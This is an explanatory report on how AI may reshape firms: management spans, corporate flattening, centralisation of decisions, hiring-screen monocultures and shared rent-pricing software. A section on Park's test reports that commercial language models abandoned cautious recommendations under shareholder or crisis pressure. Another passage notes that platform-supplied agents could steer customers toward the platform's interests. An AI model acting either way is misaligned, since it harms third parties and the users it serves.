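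Hiring fewer juniors makes a firm less flat, at least at first. If a firm with 100 supervisors and 600 juniors loses 50 juniors and doesn't replace them, the average span of its supervisors narrows from 6 juniors to 5.5. Its managerial intensity rises, although no one has become a manager. In Xu and colleagues' model, spans also narrow when AI does the easier tasks. A firm may later decide that it has too many supervisors, so cuts to management could come some years after cuts to junior hiring.

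Payroll records support the same conclusion. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data on millions of US workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Age is not the same as rank, but few managers are under 26, so a large loss of managerial jobs to AI would probably have shown up among the experienced workers.

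### How many people managers supervise now

Harter's *Span of Control* reports Gallup's survey finding that the average US manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024. The 2025 average was nearly 50% higher than in 2013, which implies a 2013 average of a little over eight. About 70% of the increase since 2013 had therefore happened by 2024.

The median manager still leads five or six people, and 66% of managers lead fewer than ten. The average rose because the share of managers with 25 or more direct reports grew by two percentage points in a year, to 13%. If two managers in every hundred went from six direct reports to sixty, the average would rise by 1.1, almost all of the increase Gallup measured.

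The typical worker is on a larger team than the typical manager leads, because large teams contain more people. According to Gallup, 37% of managers lead fewer than five people, and about another 29% lead five to nine. Even if all these managers had the largest team in their bracket, they would account for only about a third of all direct reports. At least two-thirds of workers therefore have a manager with ten or more direct reports, and the growth of very large teams affects more workers than one would expect from the stable median team size.

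Smaller firms show a similar trend. Gusto, a company that runs payrolls for small businesses, reported in 2025 that its customers had about six workers for each manager, up from just over three in 2019. Its customers are not a random sample of employers, but the low 2019 figure suggests that many owners had appointed managers for very small teams.

In a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about 41% of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year, according to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*. In Ewens and Giroud's data, a firm changed its number of layers in only 3.9% of cases per year, and a quarter of those changes were cuts, so about 1% of firms removed a layer each year. The two sources cover different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from what people mean by a layer. An employee whose department loses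 its deputy heads has seen a layer disappear, even if the rest of the company still has that rank.

Measured managerial intensity depends just as much on definitions. Harter cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics for a ratio of one manager to every 11.5 employees, which is a managerial intensity of about 9%. Gulati and colleagues report an average of 25%, even though they exclude first-line supervisors. Their figure covers large listed companies and counts anyone with a senior enough title, including some specialists who supervise nobody. The two figures therefore can't be usefully compared, though a trend within either series is informative.

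### What companies announced, and what followed

Fortune (2026) describes AI as both the cause of wider spans and the justification for them. Gallup's figures do not establish that AI is the cause, because they measure team size and not whether teams use AI. Companies at least state a reason in their announcements, though they have an interest in which one they give.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in September 2024 that each major part of the company should raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% within about six months. For a unit with six contributors per manager, that means about 11% fewer managers at the same headcount. Fortune (2025) presented Amazon's removal of middle managers as part of a move to a leaner, AI-ready structure. In October 2025 Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, and an executive's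 message to staff mentioned AI. Days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He blamed the layers that had built up during rapid growth. Amazon announced a further 16,000 cuts in January 2026.

Meta began flattening earlier, in March 2023, after its workforce had almost doubled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, to about 86,000. Mark Zuckerberg announced 10,000 job cuts, on top of 11,000 the previous autumn, and asked many managers to become individual contributors. Meta wanted managers to have no more than ten direct reports so that they had time for their teams. The workforce fell to about 67,000 by the end of 2023 and rose to 74,000 a year later. In 2026 Meta created an applied AI engineering unit with up to 50 people per manager. Experienced engineers may need little supervision, so a ratio that suits this unit could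 fail in customer support or advertising sales.

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, has given different explanations for two rounds of job cuts. In March 2025 it laid off 931 people and moved 193 managers into jobs without subordinates. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said the aim was not to replace people with AI. In February 2026 the company cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, and its share price jumped. Dorsey said that AI tools, together with smaller and flatter teams, had changed how a company could work. He also acknowledged that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. Its workforce had more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, and even after the cuts it was about one and a half times as large as in 2019.

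AI may have helped Block run with fewer people, but the company had tripled its staff in four years and had reasons to cut anyway. Investors are also likely to prefer hearing that a company has become more productive to hearing that it over-hired, which gives executives a reason to emphasise AI.

Bayer, the German pharmaceuticals and agriculture company, flattened its management substantially without crediting AI. Its chief executive, Bill Anderson, argued that too many managers and an internal rulebook of more than 1,300 pages were slowing everyone down. Under a plan he called dynamic shared ownership, Bayer removed layers of management and about 12,000 jobs, many of them managerial, by mid-2025. It wanted to save €2 billion a year by 2026. Bayer also had heavy debts and costly lawsuits over its weedkiller Roundup, so it needed the savings regardless of Anderson's views on hierarchy.

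### Hiring booms and job titles

The wider labour market gives the same reason for caution as these companies' histories. US job advertisements for middle managers were about 42% lower in late 2025 than at their peak, according to figures from the data firm Revelio Labs reported in Quartz's *Middle managers have the jobs AI still can't do* (2026). Advertisements peaked in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT became available. Employers had hired at an exceptional rate after the pandemic, so some of the fall was a return to normal.

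Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, tested the link to AI more directly by matching job advertisements with a Census Bureau survey of AI use. They found no sign that firms or industries with more AI adoption had reduced their advertisements, and concluded that AI did not contribute even modestly to the general slowdown. But they looked at total advertisements, so a rise in other vacancies could hide a fall in managerial ones. *Skill Deprioritization* has a related weakness, because hiring was also falling in the year after ChatGPT's release. Its comparison removes the part of the slowdown that affected all firms equally, but not any extra fall at companies with many office jobs.

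Changes in job titles can also look like changes in hierarchy. Cohen, Gurun and Ozel (2023) found that US firms use managerial titles much more often just above the salary at which managers can lose their right to overtime pay. Some of these "managers" do the same work as colleagues without the title. If a firm drops such titles, its managerial intensity falls even though its hierarchy stays the same.

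Relabelling is easy because most managers also do non-managerial work. In Gallup's survey, 97% did, and it took up a median of 40% of their time. A company can reclassify a manager of six people as an individual contributor and assign her team to another manager. It will then report fewer managers and a wider span of control, but the six may still bring her their questions.

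## Do the decisions go to workers, to headquarters or to software suppliers?

When a company removes a layer of managers, someone else has to make the decisions those managers used to make. The company can pass them down to workers or up to headquarters. If it relies on software for recommendations, the software's supplier also gains some influence.

A retail chain that dismisses its regional managers might let each shop manager set prices, or have a pricing team at headquarters set them for every shop. The organisation chart would be equally flat in both cases.

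The large American firms that flattened before 2000 seem to have moved decisions both up and down. Among Rajan and Wulf's firms, the average number of managers between the chief executive and a division head fell from 1.58 in 1986 to 1.15 in 1999. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Move from Tall to Flat*, this centralised firms by giving chief executives direct contact with people further down, but those people also gained authority. Wulf later added interviews and chief executives' calendars to the historical records. She found that flattening had moved some decision rights from division managers to functional managers at the top, who run an activity such as finance or marketing for the whole company (Roberto, 2012).

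### Knowledge that is hard to send upwards

The classic argument for leaving decisions with the people on the spot comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. His 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" replied to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who believed that a well-informed planning board could run an economy efficiently. Hayek thought that no board could ever be well enough informed, because much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. The person who has this knowledge can act on it at once, but it would often be out of date by the time it reached a planner. Some of it is also tacit, meaning that its holder cannot easily write it down.

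A headquarters is a central planner on a smaller scale. A shop manager may know that the road outside will close on Saturday, or that a regular customer buys for a whole care home. Hayek's argument implies that she should decide what to order, but also that the case for letting her decide would be weaker if software could collect and interpret such knowledge.

### When central control pays

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model this with two local managers and a headquarters. Suppose each manager runs a café, which is an asset controlled by whoever owns it. The managers put effort into things like learning what the neighbourhood wants to eat, and headquarters makes an effort of its own. No contract can specify all of this in advance. Afterwards the three parties divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, a rule that bases each party's share on what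 it adds to every group it could join.

A manager who owns her café can still run it if she falls out with headquarters. She therefore gets more of the benefit of her effort than a manager who does not own her café, and has a stronger reason to work hard.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth £10 when she works with headquarters and together they control only her café.

- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination. The same hour is worth £10 × λ if headquarters controls both cafés and runs them together. λ is at least 1.
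- α (alpha) is the manager's independence. The hour is worth £10 × α if she runs her café without headquarters. α lies between 0 and 1.

One part of each manager's reward reflects what all three parties produce together, and it is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest depends on ownership. For each £10, the Shapley value gives her λ/6 of it if headquarters owns both cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her own. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

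λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. If coordination also makes a manager's effort sufficiently more valuable, central ownership strengthens everyone's incentives and produces a higher total surplus. With α at 0.2, that effort has to become more than 1.6 times as valuable.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ is only 1.4, central ownership reduces managers' effort but increases headquarters' effort, and centralising is still the better choice if headquarters' effort matters much more than theirs. A firm below the threshold therefore can't conclude that it should leave control with its managers.

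In the model so far, headquarters can run a café as well as its manager can. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection by assuming that each café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge, which she cannot hand over. Owning the second café no longer helps headquarters when it works with only the first manager, so its incentives are the same whoever owns the cafés. The managers' incentives are weaker if they own nothing, so local ownership is then always better, however large λ is.

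AI changes this result in two ways. First, it makes tacit knowledge transferable. Software can learn from sales records, sensor data and recordings of skilled people at work, and the firm can send what it learns to headquarters with the rest of its data. The earlier condition in the model, λ > 1 + 3α, then applies again.

The second is that headquarters can process more information. Suppose there are N sites, of which headquarters can handle only K at a time, and that it achieves the gain from coordination only at those K. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

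λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

For ten sites and an α of 0.2, the last bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. The required gain then depends on how many sites headquarters can handle:

| Sites headquarters can process, out of 10 | Coordination gain (λ) that is enough for central ownership |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

A headquarters that can process five sites meets the condition for centralising if coordination makes managers' effort about two and a half times as valuable. One that can process all ten needs an improvement of only 24%. Better computers cannot lower the threshold beyond that, because the rest of it comes from the managers' independence. If α were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the threshold with all ten sites would be about 1.6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so centralising may be worthwhile at smaller gains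 than the table shows.

Nobody has measured λ or α in a real firm, so the model shows the direction of AI's effect but not its size. It also treats the gain from coordination as the same for any combination of sites, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption. A chain of petrol stations along one motorway might gain a lot from setting prices together, while a petrol station and a hotel under the same owner might gain almost nothing.

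A higher total surplus does not mean local managers are better off. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) show this in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* with a model of a wholesaler and a retailer. Their joint revenue is the square root of one's effort times the other's, and each bears a cost of half the square of their own effort. As long as the wholesaler depends on what the retailer knows about local customers, they split the revenue equally. Each chooses an effort of 1/4 and is left with 3/32 after costs.

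If the wholesaler's software learns what the retailer knows, the wholesaler can pay the retailer for the time and effort. Both now make an effort of 1/2. Revenue doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, and the total surplus rises by a third, from 3/16 to 1/4, all of which goes to the wholesaler. The retailer works twice as hard for the same 1/8, which now only just covers the cost of the work. A manager who expects this has less reason to acquire local knowledge and good reason to keep software from recording what she already knows.

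### Cookies, satellites and intranets

Firms began taking decisions away from local managers long before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s ran its shops from an expert system (a program that applies rules written by specialists) at headquarters. The system used live forecasts of customer numbers to set when each shop mixed dough and baked, which varieties it emphasised and whether it called in extra staff. It also set when shops handed out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said the co-founder, Debbi Fields.

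Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987 a private satellite network gave headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, a live view of sales of each product in every shop. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating restocking orders for each shop and sharing the data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters, each responsible for a category of goods, decided what every shop would stock and how much.

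These examples suit the theory well. A cookie shop sells a few standard products, and a chain that buys in bulk gains from ordering centrally, so α is probably low and λ high. Two retailers can show that centralising is possible, but not how common it is.

The 2014 study by Bloom and colleagues on intranets and planning software covers many more firms. The working-paper version, *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013), opens with two jobs that technology changed in opposite ways. A century ago, ambassadors could decide matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Once communication became easy, governments could make these decisions themselves. Over the same period, nurses gained authority because technology let them diagnose many complaints that used to require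 a doctor.

To test this contrast, interviewers telephoned plant managers in the summer of 2006. They asked how much a plant manager could invest without headquarters' approval, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. Bloom and colleagues combined the answers into a score for each plant manager's autonomy and matched it to separate records of the technology each firm used. The analysis covers about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries.

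Autonomy was about 0.19 standard deviations higher at firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which combines a company's data on orders, stocks, production and staff in one system. It was lower by about the same amount at firms with an intranet, which in these data means dedicated lines connecting the firm's sites, so the two effects would roughly cancel out at a firm with both. Factory workers more often decided the pace of work and who did which task at firms with computer-aided design and manufacturing software. They decided these things less often at firms with an intranet, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

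These are correlations, and a firm that already trusts its plant managers may be more likely to buy them good software. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for something that affects whether a firm buys ERP but not how it is organised. They used the firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP supplier, has its headquarters. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and the estimates from this method also showed that ERP raised autonomy.

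But the estimated effect was about nine times the original one, which is hard to believe. Distance did not predict a firm's size, its workers' skills or its use of intranets, so the direction of the effect may still be right. For intranets, the paper used differences between countries in the price of data lines and got a similar result. When it used both methods together, the intranet result was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that these technologies have opposite effects is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of those effects.

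AI can move decisions in either direction. An assistant that tells a machine operator how to clear a fault can let the operator decide more, as diagnostic tools do for a nurse. A system that condenses every plant's reports into a page for the head of operations can let headquarters decide more, as the telegraph did for governments with ambassadors abroad.

Evidence on more recent software suggests that decisions move to headquarters. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a US Census Bureau working paper, covers more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015, when the use of data to forecast outcomes was growing quickly. Headquarters' control over which data the plants gathered was associated with less delegation of decisions and with more employees knowing their numerical targets. Forecasting software may differ from ERP because it lets headquarters judge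 a plant without asking the manager. As with the raw comparisons for ERP, a firm that was already centralising for other reasons could show the same pattern.

### Knowledge that flows the other way

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give reasons why some decisions would stay local. Software may fail in rare situations for which it has little data. Distance can matter even between machines. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer itself. Laws may also require a person to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves, though the decline may not be steady, because local decisions are especially valuable in turbulent times.

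In the published discussion *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions the model's starting point, pointing out that much tacit knowledge is at headquarters. A café franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many of the local manager's decisions. If AI makes the head office's know-how easy to copy, the café owner may no longer need the head office. An independent restaurant could forecast demand and plan its stock in ways that used to require a large company's resources.

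Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the logic can run in this direction, but think that central control still wins where the gains from coordination are large. The disagreement is therefore about which kind of knowledge AI makes easier to move. General know-how, such as how to plan a menu or negotiate with a supplier, is probably easier to move because a model can learn it once and be sold to everyone, which favours Goldfarb's view. But a chain has sales data from hundreds of cafés, so it can see whether a new sandwich sells badly everywhere or only on one street. An independent owner with the same AI has data from only her own café and can't tell the difference unless somebody pools the data of many independents.

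Goldfarb answers that a platform can do the pooling. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, whose software runs online shops, provide logistics, payments and analytics to millions of small sellers, who still make their own business decisions. The evidence on ride-hailing suggests that platforms don't always leave important decisions, such as the price, to the small businesses they coordinate. Uber's drivers are also independent in law, but Uber sets the fare, their pay and the rules for removing drivers.

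He also expects powerful AI to spread quickly, as the internet did. By late 2024, about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. If several suppliers compete and some models are open for anyone to use, headquarters will have no monopoly on the technology. But wide access to AI doesn't by itself give employees more authority. For example, a shop assistant with an excellent chatbot on her phone still has to sell at the price headquarters set.

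### Does a market create knowledge or only collect it?

The economist Daron Acemoglu has asked whether Hayek would have been happy with central planning if planners' computing power had "improved tremendously". He reads Hayek's argument against central planning as a claim about computation, and that has always bothered him. If the argument is only about computation, it weakens as computers improve and offers no protection against the concentration of power that worries Acemoglu.

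The economist Lynne Kiesling rejects this reading in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, a reply to Acemoglu published in Knowledge Problem. She argues that Hayek's problem was that nobody has access to other people's minds, which more computing power does not change. She adds that some of the relevant knowledge doesn't exist until a person has to choose. For example, she might not know what she would pay for a can of sparkling water if asked out of the blue, but she would find out at an airport with a free drinking fountain, or at a lakeside café after walking five miles in the heat.

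Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, which responds to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among others, makes a similar argument using the Sony Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one. More data about what customers said they wanted would not have revealed this, because the demand came partly from the product itself. The institute also points out that somebody has to decide which data to collect, so the software's training already includes some of the human judgement it is supposed to replace.

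Both arguments are stronger against planning a whole economy than against central control of a firm. A chain with 500 shops can also create knowledge by trying things out. It can sell a new product in 50 of them at three different prices and see what people buy, which is a better experiment than any single shop manager could run. The Walkman was a decision from the top, because Morita overruled the rest of his company. It shows that an unusual judgement can beat the data, but not that the judgement has to be local.

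Central control reduces the number of people who can try something different. If 500 shop managers each choose their own stock, a few will have unusual ideas, and one or two of those will work. A central pricing or buying team tests only its own ideas and those its software generates. A firm could keep some of this variety by letting each manager control a small part of the shelves, and could then measure the value of their ideas.

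### Expert help for frontline workers

The most hopeful argument for workers treats the firm as a knowledge hierarchy, in which workers pass the cases they can't decide up to a manager. If an AI system gives a clerk or a nurse an expert's knowledge, she can decide harder cases herself.

*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) argues that expert knowledge flattens a firm's hierarchy only if the firm also transfers the authority to act on it. Suppose an insurer's software classifies a disputed claim as valid. The insurer can let a clerk pay the claim immediately, send the result to her supervisor for approval, or have the software pay the claim without a clerk. The technology is the same in all three cases, but only the first gives the clerk more say.

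The paper suggests measuring this directly by checking whether frontline workers can act on the AI's advice on their own, who receives the advice first, and what happens when a worker disagrees with the software. These checks would also identify cases where a clerk is formally allowed to disagree but has to fill in a form and explain herself each time.

Firms may have reasons to hold back authority even when the tool is good. People who can always defer to software have less incentive to develop their own judgement. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites theoretical work in which a principal (the person who delegates a task) avoids handing decisions to a more accurate AI for this reason. An employer with the same worry might protect junior staff's skills by withholding the AI's answers until they have formed a view. Another might decide that it no longer needs their judgement and save on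 those skills, but neither would be giving them more authority.

### The supplier as a third decision-maker

Headquarters and frontline workers may both use software from an outside company. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements distinguishes three levels of control over a commercial AI model. The supplier trains the model, the firm writes its instructions and designs the work around it, and employees put questions to it. The firm can adjust the last two levels but not the training. If the supplier has trained the model to favour certain values, the firm's managers are still responsible for decisions that rest on priorities they didn't choose.

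Park used 20 business dilemmas to test how firmly these priorities hold. In one, contamination in a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model has to recommend either monitoring it while production continues or halting production to find the source. He posed each dilemma neutrally, then added one of three kinds of pressure: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis or strong competition. He asked each version 50 times. For dilemmas in which a model favoured the cautious or principled option in the neutral version, he counted how often the pressure changed its usual recommendation.

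| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured the cautious or principled option | Cases in which pressure reversed this |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta), before training towards the supplier's values | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama, after that training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 20 of 20 | 2% |

The two Llama rows are the best evidence that training causes the rigidity, because they compare the same model before and after training. In a second test, Park asked both versions to rank five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs. Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time before the training and 28% afterwards, while the share of rankings with customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The training changed the model's priorities but did not make it neutral.

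Suppliers' models also differed. In three dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, pressure reversed GPT's recommendation in seven of nine cases and Claude's in one. Two competing firms with the same problem could therefore get different advice from different models.

Rigid recommendations are not necessarily bad. Most people who eat the food would be glad that a sentence about shareholders did not make the software recommend keeping the plant running. A manager can also ignore the advice. Park's test used short prompts and small models that suppliers have since replaced, and a firm that gave detailed reasons might have had more success in changing the advice. The supplier's power over a single decision is therefore modest. It is greater over thousands of routine decisions that nobody has time to reconsider, and greater still when many firms rely on the same supplier.

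### One screening supplier, 156 employers

Researchers have been able to measure this in hiring. Many employers share suppliers because few have the resources to build their own systems, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used hiring software from one supplier, HireVue. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) predicted that sharing systems would lead employers to reject the same people. When employers screen separately, differences in their needs, their managers' preferences and even their prejudices give an applicant several distinct chances.

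In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction with data from pymetrics, a supplier whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thinking. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. On average, the model recommended 58% of the applicants for a position, and employers usually rejected the others without further review.

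In the clearest cases, different employers used exactly the same model, and 42 models were shared in this way. An applicant who failed at one company was certain to fail at another using the same model, though she might reasonably have seen the second application as a new chance. Few applicants ran into this, because most applied only once through pymetrics.

The wider effect comes from models that differ but are similar. Twelve of the games are the same for every job, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% failed at all ten. If each application had an independent 42% chance of failure, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This benchmark is rough because some positions are stricter than others, but Bommasani and colleagues' calculation allows for this and also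 finds far more applicants rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

They compared this with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found that total rejections were about as common as they would be if each company decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because Kline and colleagues made their invented applicants equally appealing to employers. Real applicants differ, and a weak candidate would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used a different test.

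A simulation partly answers this objection. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, as if each had applied for every job. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models, so none was unsuitable for every job. In a more realistic version, people applied only to jobs connected to the ones they had chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. Passing a model only put an applicant in the pool that a recruiter would look at.

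Sharing a supplier can also hide discrimination. American regulators look more closely when a group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Across all of pymetrics' clients, Black applicants passed 52.5% of the time and white applicants 58.3%, a ratio of 90%, which looks acceptable. But 10.6% of individual positions had a statistically significant gap that breached the 80% rule for Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. These figures cover only applicants who had stated their race, about 40% of the total.

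It is less clear how much a shared system harms applicants as a group. The number of vacancies does not change when employers share a supplier, so when one person is rejected repeatedly, another may get a job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore looks at who ultimately gets the jobs instead of who passes the first screen. It also discusses an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, that people whom a shared system shuts out everywhere could reasonably object to it if a cheap alternative would reduce the number of such people, not merely shut out different ones.

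Formally, each of the 156 employers made its own hiring decisions. Each also influenced its model by choosing which employees the model should learn from. But pymetrics chose the games, how to score them and how long to keep the results. Only pymetrics held records that connected the rejections, so no employer could see that an applicant it turned down had also failed elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues could study these records because pymetrics agreed, under a non-disclosure agreement, to share them until the end of 2025.

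## Does automated coordination make large firms larger, and who gets the gains?

Firms can coordinate with each other by merging, by contracting or by using the same software. Pymetrics, for example, influenced hiring at 156 employers without owning any of them. AI could make all three methods cheaper, and the size of firms will depend partly on which cost falls the most.

### Two opposite predictions

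Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make firms larger and industries more concentrated, because it lets one headquarters control more sites. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues examine the other side of Coase's comparison, the cost of dealing with outsiders. They argue that AI agents could compare prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that sellers honor them at very low cost, which would change what firms make and what they buy.

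Suppose a furniture maker pays £40 per delivery for its own van and driver, plus £10 for scheduling and supervision. A haulier would charge £34, but finding one, agreeing terms and checking its work costs another £20, so the firm keeps its own van, at £50 against £54. If software halves both the £10 and the £20, the haulier becomes cheaper, at £44 against £45. Equal percentage cuts favour the market here because dealing with the haulier cost more to begin with. If software instead cut the £10 by 90% and the £20 by half, the firm would keep its van, at £41 against £44.

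Shahidi and colleagues also give reasons why cheap agents may not improve markets. If anyone can send hundreds of tailored job applications, employers have to spend more sorting them. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to even out prices between shops, but it mostly did not.

The outcome also depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues contrast agents that users bring themselves with "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent may work better on its own site, but it can steer customers towards what benefits the platform. The platform might also refuse to deal with outside agents. Cheap agents could then lead to many small sellers who all depend on one large company, as Uber's drivers do.

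### What earlier technology did to firm size

Long before AI agents existed, economists tested the prediction that information technology (IT) would make firms smaller. In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues examined whether computers explained why the average US firm was losing employees. They found that firms became smaller in industries that had invested in IT, mostly one to two years after the investment.

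Later studies found growing concentration. In American retail, the average market share of an industry's four largest firms rose from 30% in the 1990s to more than 40% in the 2010s, according to ProMarket. Bessen's *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2017) attributed much of the rise in US concentration to proprietary IT, the systems that firms build for their own use.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if sales and staff grow at different rates. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues studied about 5,000 US firms and found that IT raised sales more than employment, with the largest gains at firms that were already large. In their model, a chain can write its best shop's routines into software and copy them to every other shop. If the chain doubles its sales with 40% more staff on the same pay, its market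 share grows, but the share of its revenue that goes to workers falls by 30%.

Industries can become more concentrated without a few firms taking over the whole economy. According to *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, the top US firms have increasingly specialised in industries where concentration is rising, and their share of all jobs has stayed roughly the same.

There is less evidence on AI, and it is mixed. A study of China between 2010 and 2020 by Lu, Phillips and Yang, included in the research review *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), found that cloud computing reduced concentration and AI increased it. One possible reason is that a small firm can rent computing power, whereas the AI of that decade usually needed specialists and a firm's own data. In Babina and colleagues' US data, firms that invested in AI grew faster, mainly through new products, and this growth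 was concentrated among larger firms. But *Competition in the age of AI*, an OECD working paper, found no significant link between adopting non-generative AI and greater market power.

Firms can rent generative AI much as they rent cloud computing, so it might help small firms more than large ones. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) concludes that AI lowers the smallest size at which a firm can compete in many markets. So far, though, larger firms are more likely to use AI. In US Census data from August 2026, compiled by Poleg, about a fifth of the smallest employers and more than a third of the largest reported using it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that US public companies in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, although large adopters used it less per employee.

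One-person firms are becoming more common, but the trend began before generative AI. The Census Bureau counted 27.1 million US businesses without employees in 2019 and 29.8 million in 2022. Many of these are people who drive for companies like Uber, so the increase is weak evidence that more people are working independently. Carta, which manages share records for start-ups, reported that the proportion of new start-ups with a single founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to about 36% in the first half of 2025. Some of these founders may use AI in place of a co-founder, but a sole founder can still employ dozens of people.

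None of these figures directly tests the prediction of Shahidi and colleagues. That would require data on whether established firms buy more from outside after AI makes buying easier, which do not seem to exist yet. AI has probably not had time to change the size of most firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that among firms using AI, 66% used it to help with tasks and only 2% reported cutting jobs.

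### Rivals that share pricing software

Rival firms can also coordinate without merging, by leaving the same decision to one supplier. The best-documented case is RealPage, a company whose three programs, YieldStar, AIRM and LRO, recommend rents to landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that all 20 of the largest US apartment managers had adopted such software by the end of 2019.

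The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how YieldStar and AIRM collected landlords' confidential data, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, much of it directly from the software that landlords use to run their buildings. AIRM recommended rents using one model that predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat and two that predicted how likely current tenants were to renew. Rules called guardrails could override the models, and the department alleged that these rules tended to push rents up. It also alleged that competing landlords discussed prices at meetings about the software.

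Setting rents jointly for rival landlords can be profitable even when none of them would gain by raising rents alone. Suppose a landlord lets 100 flats at $2,000 a month each. If she raises the rent by $50, three tenants leave, two of them for a rival's building. Her monthly income falls from $200,000 to 97 × $2,050 = $198,850, so she would not raise the rent on her own. But the rival gains $4,000 a month, so the two landlords together are $2,850 better off, and a program that maximises their combined income would recommend the increase.

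The same software can also help landlords respond to the market, which sometimes lowers rents. Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings that adopted it with similar buildings nearby between 2005 and 2019. Adopters charged less and filled more flats than the other buildings during the 2008–2010 recession, but charged more and filled fewer during the recovery.

Higher rents in a boom could therefore come from either better information or coordination. To separate the two, Calder-Wang and Kim looked at neighbourhoods where many buildings used the same program. Rents there were higher and occupancy lower, but use of the other program had no significant effect. They then modelled renters' choices in ten cities and found that joint pricing among users of the same software fitted the data better than independent pricing.

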